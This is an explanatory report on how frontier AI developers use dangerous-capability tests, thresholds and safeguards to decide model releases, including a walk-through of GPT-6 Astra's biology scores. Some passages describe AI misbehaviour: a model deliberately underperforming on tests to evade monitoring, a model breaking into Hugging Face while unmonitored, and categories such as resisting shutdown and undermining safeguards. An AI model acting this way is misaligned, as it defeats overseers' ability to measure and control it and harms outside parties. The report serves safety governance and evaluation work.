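# Dangerous-capability evaluations as release gates for frontier AI models

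## What dangerous-capability tests are and how they came to govern releases

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as producing a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Developers run these tests on frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Since 2023 the leading developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A company with such a framework tests a new model, compares the results with limits it set earlier, and then decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards.

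The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, used almost the same figures in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Bias, misinformation and other everyday faults fall under separate policies.

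Companies test each new model because they cannot tell from its design what it will be able to do. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously develop a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

### What the tests measure

The easiest tests to run are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. Others need people, either expert red teams who try to get dangerous help from the model or volunteers who take part in experiments. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveys how the large developers among its members combine these tests. A developer can start by comparing the new model with an older one it judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it probably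 brings no new biological danger. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer can test for a bottleneck, meaning a skill that experts think attackers need but lack. Laboratory technique is the usual example in biology.

The most direct method is to simulate a long stretch of the attack. Novices attempt the simulated steps, some with the model and some without it. The difference in their success is the model's uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with a stated baseline of other tools. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic used search engines and textbooks as the baseline and excluded other companies' language models, since including them would let each company excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

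Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model is able to do, which is only part of what makes it safe or unsafe. Propensity or alignment tests measure what a model tends to do when left to choose. Safeguard tests check whether refusals, monitoring and other protections hold up against someone trying to get past them. The Frontier Model Forum leaves both of these out of its account of capability assessment.

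Testers therefore try to measure a model's abilities separately from its refusals. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, but Anthropic estimated in 2023 that anyone with a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1% of the original training cost, so a thief would get the underlying ability. For this reason, testers often use a helpful-only model, an internal version without refusal training. If they have to test a version that refuses, they may report a refusal-adjusted score, which corrects for the questions it declined to answer. Developers make this correction in different ways, so the score means little unless the developer states the method. Testers also work on elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, because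 poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

Safeguard tests, by contrast, examine the model with its protections in place, as users would encounter it. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company could still release a model whose knowledge crossed the danger threshold if expert red teams failed to extract seriously dangerous help from the protected version.

### From threat to release

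Suppose a developer worries that its next model might help someone with a basic science education to make a known biological weapon. The decision then runs roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a threat model, an account of who could cause the harm, by what route, and what the AI model would add. Here the attacker is a novice with no expert colleagues, and the most likely contribution is practical guidance that textbooks do not give.
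2. It sets a capability threshold, a written description of the ability that would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's current one for this case is, in substance, that the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
3. It tests the model, usually with quick benchmarks first and slower studies if the benchmarks give cause for concern. The developer may have named an indicative threshold in advance, a score on one test that counts as evidence, but not proof, that the model has reached the capability threshold.
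4. People weigh the results. A model might do very well on written questions and still give novices little real help at a laboratory bench, and somebody has to decide what that combination means.
5. If the developer concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, or cannot rule it out, it adds safeguards. These might include refusals, monitoring of conversations, limits on who gets access, and stronger protection of the weights against theft.
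6. It estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards count. It then releases the model, restricts it to a smaller group of users, or holds it back.

When developers release a model, they publish a system card reporting their tests and safeguards. Risk can begin before release, however. A developer's own staff and systems may use a model long before the public does, which is known as internal deployment, and stolen weights are dangerous whether or not the model is on sale. The early frameworks differed in how they treated internal use. Anthropic's 2023 deployment rules covered both internal and external use. OpenAI defined deployment as only the ways of releasing a technology for outside impact, although it had separate rules for development.

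The sequence is weak at its fourth and sixth steps. A test can show that novices do somewhat better with a model, but the developer must still decide how much better is too much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, observed in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

### The first frameworks

The idea of tying a model's release to its test results came from ARC Evals, the evaluation team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team later became METR. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with the first proposal, and Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice on its policy.

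Anthropic was the first major company to adopt it, on 19 September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow when handling dangerous organisms. The company placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, which meant that it showed early signs of dangerous ability but was too unreliable for them to matter much in practice. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to detect early signs of self-replication. Level 4 had no firm definition yet, but Anthropic promised to write one before it trained a level 3 model.

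Anthropic's central promise was that if a model's abilities outran the safety measures for its level, the company would stop scaling up or delay release until the measures were ready. Because a model in training might pass a threshold between two tests, the company built in a margin. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods), and it aimed to set its warning signs sixfold below the level of real concern. A model that fell just short of the warning signs at one test would then still be below the level of concern at the next.

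The arithmetic works on paper, but Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer and that it had relied on rough estimates instead, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The company has rewritten the policy several times since. Its current labels for chemical and biological danger are CB-1, the ability to help produce known weapons, and CB-2, the ability to help produce novel ones.

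OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a stricter-looking rule. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would rate each model twice as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. The first rating covered the model without safeguards, including versions with extra training for the particular misuse, and the second covered the model with safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its second rating was "medium" or below in every area. If a model stayed at "critical" even with safeguards, OpenAI could not develop it further, except to make it safer.

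OpenAI's rule allowed the release of a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards lowered its risk rating enough. In one of the company's worked examples, a newly trained model is rated "high" for persuasion. The company adds safeguards, tests again, gets a rating of "medium" and approves the release. OpenAI also said that limiting a model to trusted users might count as a safeguard. The rule therefore depended on how well the company could measure the effect of its own safeguards, and OpenAI called its risk levels speculative at the time. For a model rated "critical" before safeguards, OpenAI also asked for dependable evidence that the model would not start tasks at that level of danger unless somebody told it to. Capability tests cannot provide that evidence, because it concerns the model's propensity to act.

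OpenAI replaced this scheme in April 2025 and changed what High and Critical mean. They now describe a model's capability, regardless of its safeguards. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

Google DeepMind announced its own framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes how the company would identify the ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capability it would need to play a part in each. The company called these minimums Critical Capability Levels, its term for capability thresholds. "Early warning evaluations" would show when a model was approaching one. Unlike OpenAI's framework, the announcement contained no fixed rule barring release. If a model triggered a warning,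 the company would respond with a mitigation plan that took account of the overall balance of benefits and risks. This leaves the company more room for judgement and makes it harder for an outsider to say that it has broken a commitment.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed up to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

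### How many companies have one, and what the policies share

The usual count of companies with published frontier AI safety policies is twelve. It comes from the December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) still used METR's figures. Twelve is better read as a minimum, because a footnote in METR's March 2025 edition mentions that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, which it did not include. The list has ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories. The other six are IBM, Samsung, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

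METR looked for nine elements in each policy, and the two editions show how the policies changed over nine months.

| Element | Policies with it, March 2025 | Policies with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on the deployed model | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
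| Full elicitation during tests | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability measures | 10 | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

All twelve companies promise safeguards, some form of oversight and a way to revise their own policies. Fewer commit to the elements that would make a release gate work. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds in METR's sense, and five of the twelve make no commitment to draw out a model's full ability when they test it. A threshold is not much use if the tests understate what the model can do. METR counted what companies wrote, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they did.

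Policies that share an element can still differ substantially. METR found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but Cohere's policy deals largely with risks to its business customers, such as insecure code. Most companies describe their thresholds in words, while xAI and Magic rely on benchmark scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks also vary in how often companies test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and whether the last resort is to pause development or to delete the model's weights.

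Anterola and colleagues consider the differences themselves a safety problem. Many of the tests are private, so outsiders struggle to check whether a model has crossed a line or whether one company's line is stricter than another's. A company with strict limits also comes under pressure to match a laxer competitor. They propose common minimum thresholds, with companies free to set stricter ones. When they tried to work out such a minimum for biological risk, they found that the public evidence was too limited to support a number.

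## Which dangers are tested and why they are assessed separately

A developer cannot test for every way in which a model might do harm, so each safety framework starts from a list of dangers. OpenAI has published its rules for choosing them. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- The risk is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal route from the capability to severe harm.
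- It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- It is severe, on the scale of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It is net new. Without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
- It is instantaneous or irremediable. People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no workable remedy exists.

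OpenAI tests for the tracked capabilities at each major release. It credits Meta's framework with some of the thinking behind the criteria.

Whether a risk is net new depends on the baseline. OpenAI suggests comparing against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example, for novel weapons, of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. None of these baselines rises with each new model. If a company compared each model only with the one before it, small increases could add up to a large danger without any single model appearing to add much.

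A danger can be grave and still fail the requirement that it be measurable. OpenAI has a second group, called Research Categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. The group has five categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Sandbagging means performing differently in safety tests than in real use. Undermining safeguards covers deception and sabotage aimed at the controls on the model. The fifth category is nuclear and radiological capability.

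OpenAI has set no High or Critical threshold for any of these five. It promises to develop threat models and tests for them, and lists a potential response to each. For example, if a model sandbags, OpenAI might use a cautious upper estimate of its true score.

The criteria led OpenAI to split up autonomy, which was a single category in 2023. In 2025 it made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category of its own, reasoning that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities would be a plausible, net new and possibly irremediable risk, and that it already measured this ability with different tests. It judged the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication too immature to make them Tracked Categories as well. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely because it concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria.

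### How the lists compare

Other companies draw the boundary elsewhere. Anthropic limits its policy to the catastrophic risks it ranks highest, and gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples. Google DeepMind has recently added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its Critical Capability Levels and mark the point where a model could cause significant but not severe harm. (They have no connection with OpenAI's Tracked Categories.)

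OpenAI now keeps two lists of dangers, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026. The newer framework explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European rules, and it uses a legal definition of serious harm with a much lower threshold.

| Danger | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
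|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons | One critical level, one lower tracked level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Listed, but the upper tiers describe only chemical and biological threats | None | Same levels as chemical and biological |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Three tiers | None | One critical level |
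| Manipulation | None | Listed, no tiers yet | None | One critical level, exploratory |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | One threshold | Two critical levels |
| Model acting outside human control | Research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One threshold | One lower tracked level |

The most striking gap in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is cyberattack, for which OpenAI and Google DeepMind both set thresholds. A model therefore cannot cross a cyber threshold under Anthropic's policy, however well it does on cyber tests. This does not mean that Anthropic ignores the danger, since it deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects, and covers its legal duties in separate documents.

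Companies have moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. Five months later Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In 2026 OpenAI included the subject again, on the list it keeps for legal purposes. A company can therefore treat manipulation as a systemic risk in one document and omit it from another, so a reader checking whether a developer "covers" a danger has to ask which policy covers it and what consequence follows.

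### Why nuclear and radiological risks are mostly missing

OpenAI included nuclear and radiological weapons in one of its main categories in 2023 and moved them to the research group in 2025. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A company without access to those secrets cannot fully study the problem and would struggle to write a complete set of test questions or mark the answers. Anyone trying to build a weapon also faces physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment, that a model's advice does little to remove.

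OpenAI still builds safeguards against high-risk questions about making these weapons, and it tests how well its models refuse them. If it found that a model could give meaningful help, it would consult the US government about stronger safeguards. However, refusal tests don't measure how much the same model could help if its refusals were removed.

The argument is weaker for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so do not require a warhead design. OpenAI's main stated reason for studying nuclear risks before radiological ones is that it expects nuclear risks to be substantially worse.

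Google DeepMind groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in one category. Its threshold describes the extra harm from helping attackers with low to medium resources, and does not distinguish between the four kinds of weapon. An outsider cannot tell from that wording how much nuclear testing, if any, was done to reach a result.

### Chemical weapons, autonomy and manipulation

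The case for separately assessing the dangers that developers test is that they differ in who would cause the harm, what currently limits it, what a developer can measure before release, and which safeguards would help.

With chemical weapons, a person causes the harm and the model assists. OpenAI's High threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, whose main obstacles today are a lack of expert knowledge and of help with laboratory work. Before release, developers can measure much of the help a model could provide by testing whether it gives accurate information or can correct mistakes in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests, however, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. The useful safeguards restrict who can use the model and what they can do with it. OpenAI's examples are refusals that hold up under pressure, monitoring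 that catches misuse in time, and access only for people it has reason to trust.

Google DeepMind requires these protections for external release but not for internal use, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own staff. To guard against theft of the model's weights, it recommends "Security Level 2+", slightly above level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It reasons that theft could be very damaging, because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, but that the attackers who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to have the skill to steal the weights.

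In autonomy scenarios the model itself does the harm. It might sabotage work, evade its developer's controls or acquire resources without permission. The harm it can do is limited by its ability to act alone and by what people allow it to reach. Anthropic's threshold reflects both limits. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act alone and conceal what they are doing. Two companies could therefore run equally capable models, and only the one that gave its model more access would cross the threshold.

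Measurement is also harder. A developer can test whether a model is able to complete long tasks or hide its actions, but it also needs to know whether the model would do so unprompted, and the model may behave differently if it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model in September 2026, reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it is stronger evidence that Astra can do this than that it would do so unprompted. Even so, the ability means that a low score on a capability test could be deliberate.

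Developers can guard against misalignment and the dangers of automated AI research by isolating the model, restricting its permissions, supervising its actions and training it to be less inclined to deceive. A refusal to discuss chemical weapons would not help with either danger. The measures that do help have to work inside the company, possibly before anyone has decided on a release, so Google DeepMind extends its safeguards for these two dangers to high-risk internal deployment.

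Automated AI research also needs its own tests because it can become dangerous without anyone misbehaving. A company's staff could use a model for ordinary research and speed up progress until their oversight no longer kept pace. Google DeepMind can look at its own rate of progress as well as at test scores, because it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort than it does into using models for AI research. With weapons, by contrast, it must allow for attackers who work harder than its testers to draw out the model's abilities. For automated AI research, it also recommends stronger protection against theft, up to level 4 for a model that could replace whole research teams, because whoever held that model might soon reach every other dangerous capability.

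Manipulation does harm when someone uses it to change what many people believe and do, and a campaign on that scale has until now required many hours of human work. People also have some social defences against manipulation. Google DeepMind cites these defences and the slower pace of the harm as reasons against costly security measures.

Before release, a developer can test whether conversations with a model change people's minds. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had built new tests with human participants. Such an experiment cannot easily show what would happen if somebody ran thousands of accounts during an election, and OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better answer to influence operations than testing the model beforehand. Refusals are also less precise here than in chemistry, because a persuasive paragraph about tax policy might be honest campaigning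 or part of a covert operation, and it may be impossible to tell which from the text alone. The pattern of use across many accounts is more informative. The drawback of OpenAI's position is that if a company looks for a danger only after release, that danger cannot delay the release.

### What a combined score would hide

Suppose a developer scored each danger from 0 to 10 and took the average. Model A gets 9 for chemical weapons, 2 for autonomy and 1 for manipulation. Model B gets 1 for chemical weapons, 9 for autonomy and 2 for manipulation. Both average 4, but they need different safeguards. Model A needs refusals, usage monitoring and access limits before the public can use it. Model B needs isolation and close supervision while it is still inside the company.

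If the developer gives Model B better refusals on chemistry, its chemical score falls from 1 to 0. The average falls to about 3.7 and the model looks safer, although the danger from autonomy has not changed. Reporting the highest score instead of the average would show the 9, but readers still could not tell whether the missing safeguard was a refusal, a locked-down network or a team watching for fake accounts.

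Astra is a real example of such an uneven profile. OpenAI concluded that the model met its Critical threshold for cyber capability, the first of its models to do so. On the four biology tests OpenAI then used to look for Critical capability, Astra scored below every indicative threshold, though the company called its approach to those thresholds preliminary, so the biology result is less firm than it sounds. Because the results were separate, OpenAI could direct the extra effort at cyber harm, with stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model and stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

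A developer that applied every safeguard to every model would not need to assess each danger separately, but strict safeguards are expensive. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Google DeepMind decides against stronger security for models that help with cyberattacks partly because of the harm to innovation. The companies bear these burdens themselves, so they have a reason to judge them too high, but the burdens are real and targeted safeguards reduce them.

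Separate assessments can still support an overall judgement. Anthropic promises regular risk reports that estimate the remaining risk from each threat, then assess the total and explain whether the benefits justify it. Readers can see which threat contributed most to the total even if they disagree with it.

### When one ability serves several dangers

One weakness of separate categories is that the same abilities appear in several of them. A model that writes good software, uses tools and works alone for days might help a criminal hacker, speed up AI research and evade its own developer's controls. Google DeepMind describes tool use and reasoning as cross-cutting abilities. Anthropic warns that automated AI research alone could make all the other threats on its list develop very quickly. OpenAI points out that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get past the company's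 technical controls, which could leave OpenAI unable to track or reduce the other risks. This overlap raises the question of why companies do not simply measure general ability.

The categories describe ways a model could lead to harm, and a single ability can enable more than one of them. For example, under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High in cyber capability needs safeguards against misuse before external release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use.

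OpenAI would argue differently for the two sets of safeguards. For the safeguards against malicious users, it might argue that these users cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For the safeguards against a model acting without authorisation, it might argue that the model cannot carry out such tasks alone, that it reliably follows human values and instructions, that supervisors would catch it, or that the system gives it no means to do damage. Evidence for one set does not easily carry over to the other. For example, a model that always refuses a stranger's request to attack a company could still break into one while pursuing some other goal.

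Something close to this happened in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Safeguards against outside users would have been irrelevant, because the company itself was running the model.

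Astra was not involved in the breach, but OpenAI prepared for both misuse and misalignment of the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It expanded its testing of safeguards, tightened security, and began monitoring the model for risky actions it might take on its own wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. By the time of release, OpenAI had extended this monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools. The April 2025 framework had called for safeguards against misalignment only in large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise lists both misuse and misalignment as the risks to protect against at external release.

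The framework applies this double treatment unevenly. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that reached High in AI self-improvement would need only stronger security controls, even though OpenAI's own concern about self-improvement includes losing control of the system. OpenAI mentions requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked category, but only as a potential response under long-range autonomy. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it needed a broader approach than the current framework provides, and that it would revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment.

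## How a danger threshold becomes a set of test scores

A capability threshold describes something a person or model could do in the world, so no computer can score it directly. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on whether a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. To apply this threshold to a new model, the company has to choose what to compare that help with, find tests that can stand in for the real ability, and decide which scores would be concerning. Each step requires a judgement, and readers who see only the final score will miss most of these judgements.

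### Why the baseline year matters

OpenAI's baseline is 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, while Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons includes the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's threshold for these weapons concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it instead of recruiting a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds.

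The choice of baseline year can decide the result. In an invented example, novices complete a practice laboratory task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 25% of the time with the best models of 2023, and 40% of the time with a new model. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points against the 2021 baseline and 15 against the 2023 baseline. A company that regarded 20 points as meaningful would conclude that the model crossed the threshold against the 2021 baseline but not against the 2023 one.

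An early baseline is the more cautious choice, because everything that chatbots have added since then counts towards the threshold. But a model can then cross the threshold while offering little that people could not already get from an older chatbot. OpenAI keeps the baseline fixed and accounts for this later, by considering other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold when it judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it announces the change publicly, and that it stays more protective than the rival.

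Old baselines are also hard to recreate. Volunteers in a 2026 experiment cannot use the internet as it was in 2021, since search engines now show AI-written answers and many volunteers have used chatbots for years. A strict comparison would need an artificial control group or an estimate of how people would have done in 2021.

Some other dangers need different baselines from those used for weapons. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI's baseline is how its own researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches the High threshold if its impact equals that of giving each of those researchers a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

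### Choosing tests that stand in for the danger

Developers usually test for the skills that attackers lack today. For novices, OpenAI focuses on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up in the lab and rarely write down. A model without these skills could not pass them on, so OpenAI treats a model's scores on such tests as a proxy for the help a novice might receive.

In these tests, the model answers written questions on its own, with no novice involved, and OpenAI compares its answers with those of experts. A novice using the model might not know what to ask, might misunderstand a correct answer, or might lack the manual skill to follow it. But written tests are quick enough to run on every new model, while a laboratory study with volunteers can take months.

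OpenAI uses both kinds of evidence. It calls the automated tests "scalable evaluations" and sets an indicative threshold for each one in advance. It calls slower work, such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, "deep dives". These have no indicative thresholds, and OpenAI uses them to check whether the automated test results are broadly correct.

The value of a proxy test depends on how well its designers have identified the obstacles an attacker faces. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails a test for devising new biological threats but could still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. Developers also tend to test one model at a time, but an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for practical details.

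### Why experts set the mark

Once developers have a test, they need a score that separates reassuring results from worrying ones. They usually base it on how well human experts perform. The Frontier Model Forum explains that if a novice with a model still performs well below expert level on the key tasks, the obstacle is probably still in place. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only when people with the model approach expert ability. If someone with half an expert's skill could do serious damage, the threshold score would be too high.

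OpenAI often sets its indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of expert scores, which is roughly the score that the best fifth of the experts reached or beat. For its virology test, OpenAI took the figure from a study by SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that wrote the questions. SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts, who averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounded to 31% and used as an estimate of the 80th percentile.

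When the threshold is set at a high percentile of expert scores, a model must score higher before its result is treated as a concern. A model that scored 28% on the virology test would beat the average expert but still fall below the indicative threshold. Setting the threshold at the expert average would be more cautious but would produce more false alarms.

Some of the expert groups are also small. OpenAI based one indicative threshold on 19 scientists and another on 12. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is close to the third-highest score, so the result depends heavily on which specialists took part.

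Readers need this kind of detail to judge a score, and developers often leave it out. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts. A developer following it would state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, describe the human experts and how it recruited them, and report the uncertainty in the scores. It would also say what evidence would overturn its conclusion and whether it had registered those conditions in advance. Advance registration matters because a company that has already seen the scores can find a reason to change the threshold.

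### Alert thresholds and case-by-case judgement

The current version of Google DeepMind's framework, 3.1, published in April 2026, sets alert thresholds for the company's Critical Capability Levels. Each threshold is meant to signal that a model may reach the critical level before the company's next full assessment, so the gap between the two is a safety buffer. For instance, if a score of 80 corresponded to the critical level and models typically gained 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 65 or lower.

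Google DeepMind may base an alert threshold on expert assessments and other information, not only on test scores. When a model reaches the threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the critical level, assesses the risk, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards, but if the company decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold. This is sensible if the old threshold was badly placed, but outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a loosening unless the company publishes the old and new thresholds and its reasons for the change.

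A model can reach an alert threshold without reaching the danger threshold itself. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber capability, as Gemini 3 Pro had before it, according to the model card as quoted by the policy-analysis site ConductAtlas. Google concluded that neither model provided enough uplift to reach the Critical Capability Level, but it kept safeguards in place for cyber risks.

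Anthropic relies even less on scores fixed in advance. It wrote in July 2026 that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. It instead asks for a strong overall argument that the risk is low. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed this way, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of that model's system card. This approach avoids relying too heavily on a crude number, but Anthropic acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

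### Four biology tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra has enough detail to follow the process from beginning to end. OpenAI used four tests to look for High capability in biology:

- **Virology troubleshooting** has 322 questions, some with images. Each describes a laboratory problem and offers between four and ten statements. The model must select every true statement and no false ones.
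- **ProtocolQA Open-Ended** has 108 questions about well-known published procedures into which the question writers have introduced serious errors. The model must explain in a short answer how to fix them.
- **Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting** has 60 multiple-choice questions on points that are obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience.
- **TroubleshootingBench** has 156 short-answer questions about 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work and that are not available online.

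The indicative thresholds for three of these tests are 80th-percentile expert scores. The tacit-knowledge threshold is also 80%, but only by coincidence. For that test, OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question, and 80% of those answers were correct. A group's consensus answers usually score higher than most of its members do, so this threshold is probably harder to reach than an 80th-percentile score would have been.

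| Test | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | Yes, on both scores |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | No, on either score |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | Only after the correction |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | Yes, on both scores |

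On the raw scores, Astra is above two of the four indicative thresholds. The correction for refusals raises the count to three.

The result depends on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, a score of 63.33%. The corrected score of 90% corresponds to 54 correct answers, so Astra must have refused about 16 questions or given deliberately incomplete answers to them. OpenAI counts all of these as successes, which gives the highest score Astra could have achieved if it had answered every question.

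That upper limit is cautious, but it doesn't measure ability. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so better refusal training can raise the corrected score even when the model is no more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI noticed this effect with Astra, which refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. The company attributed most of the large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training.

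SecureBio instead excludes refused questions and calculates the share of correct answers among the rest. A pre-release version of Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, between OpenAI's two figures. Applying SecureBio's method to OpenAI's four results gives roughly 60%, 43%, 86% and 57%, assuming that the raw scores count every refusal as wrong. Astra would still be above three of the four indicative thresholds.

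The count of three is therefore fairly robust. To reach 80% on the tacit-knowledge test, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. It answered 38 of the other 44 correctly, so it seems likely that it would have, unless the refused questions were much harder. Testing a helpful-only model would have answered this more directly. OpenAI's own framework calls for testing a version that refuses a negligible share of questions, and Astra's 16 refusals out of 60 don't meet that standard.

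The ProtocolQA result is harder to explain, because Astra scored below the experts on well-known published procedures but above them on unpublished ones, which one might expect to be more difficult. The Frontier Model Forum warns that very uneven results on similar tasks can indicate a problem with the assessment itself. OpenAI also suspected that two of the three tests on which Astra scored above the threshold were becoming too easy to distinguish between strong models, and was considering retiring them.

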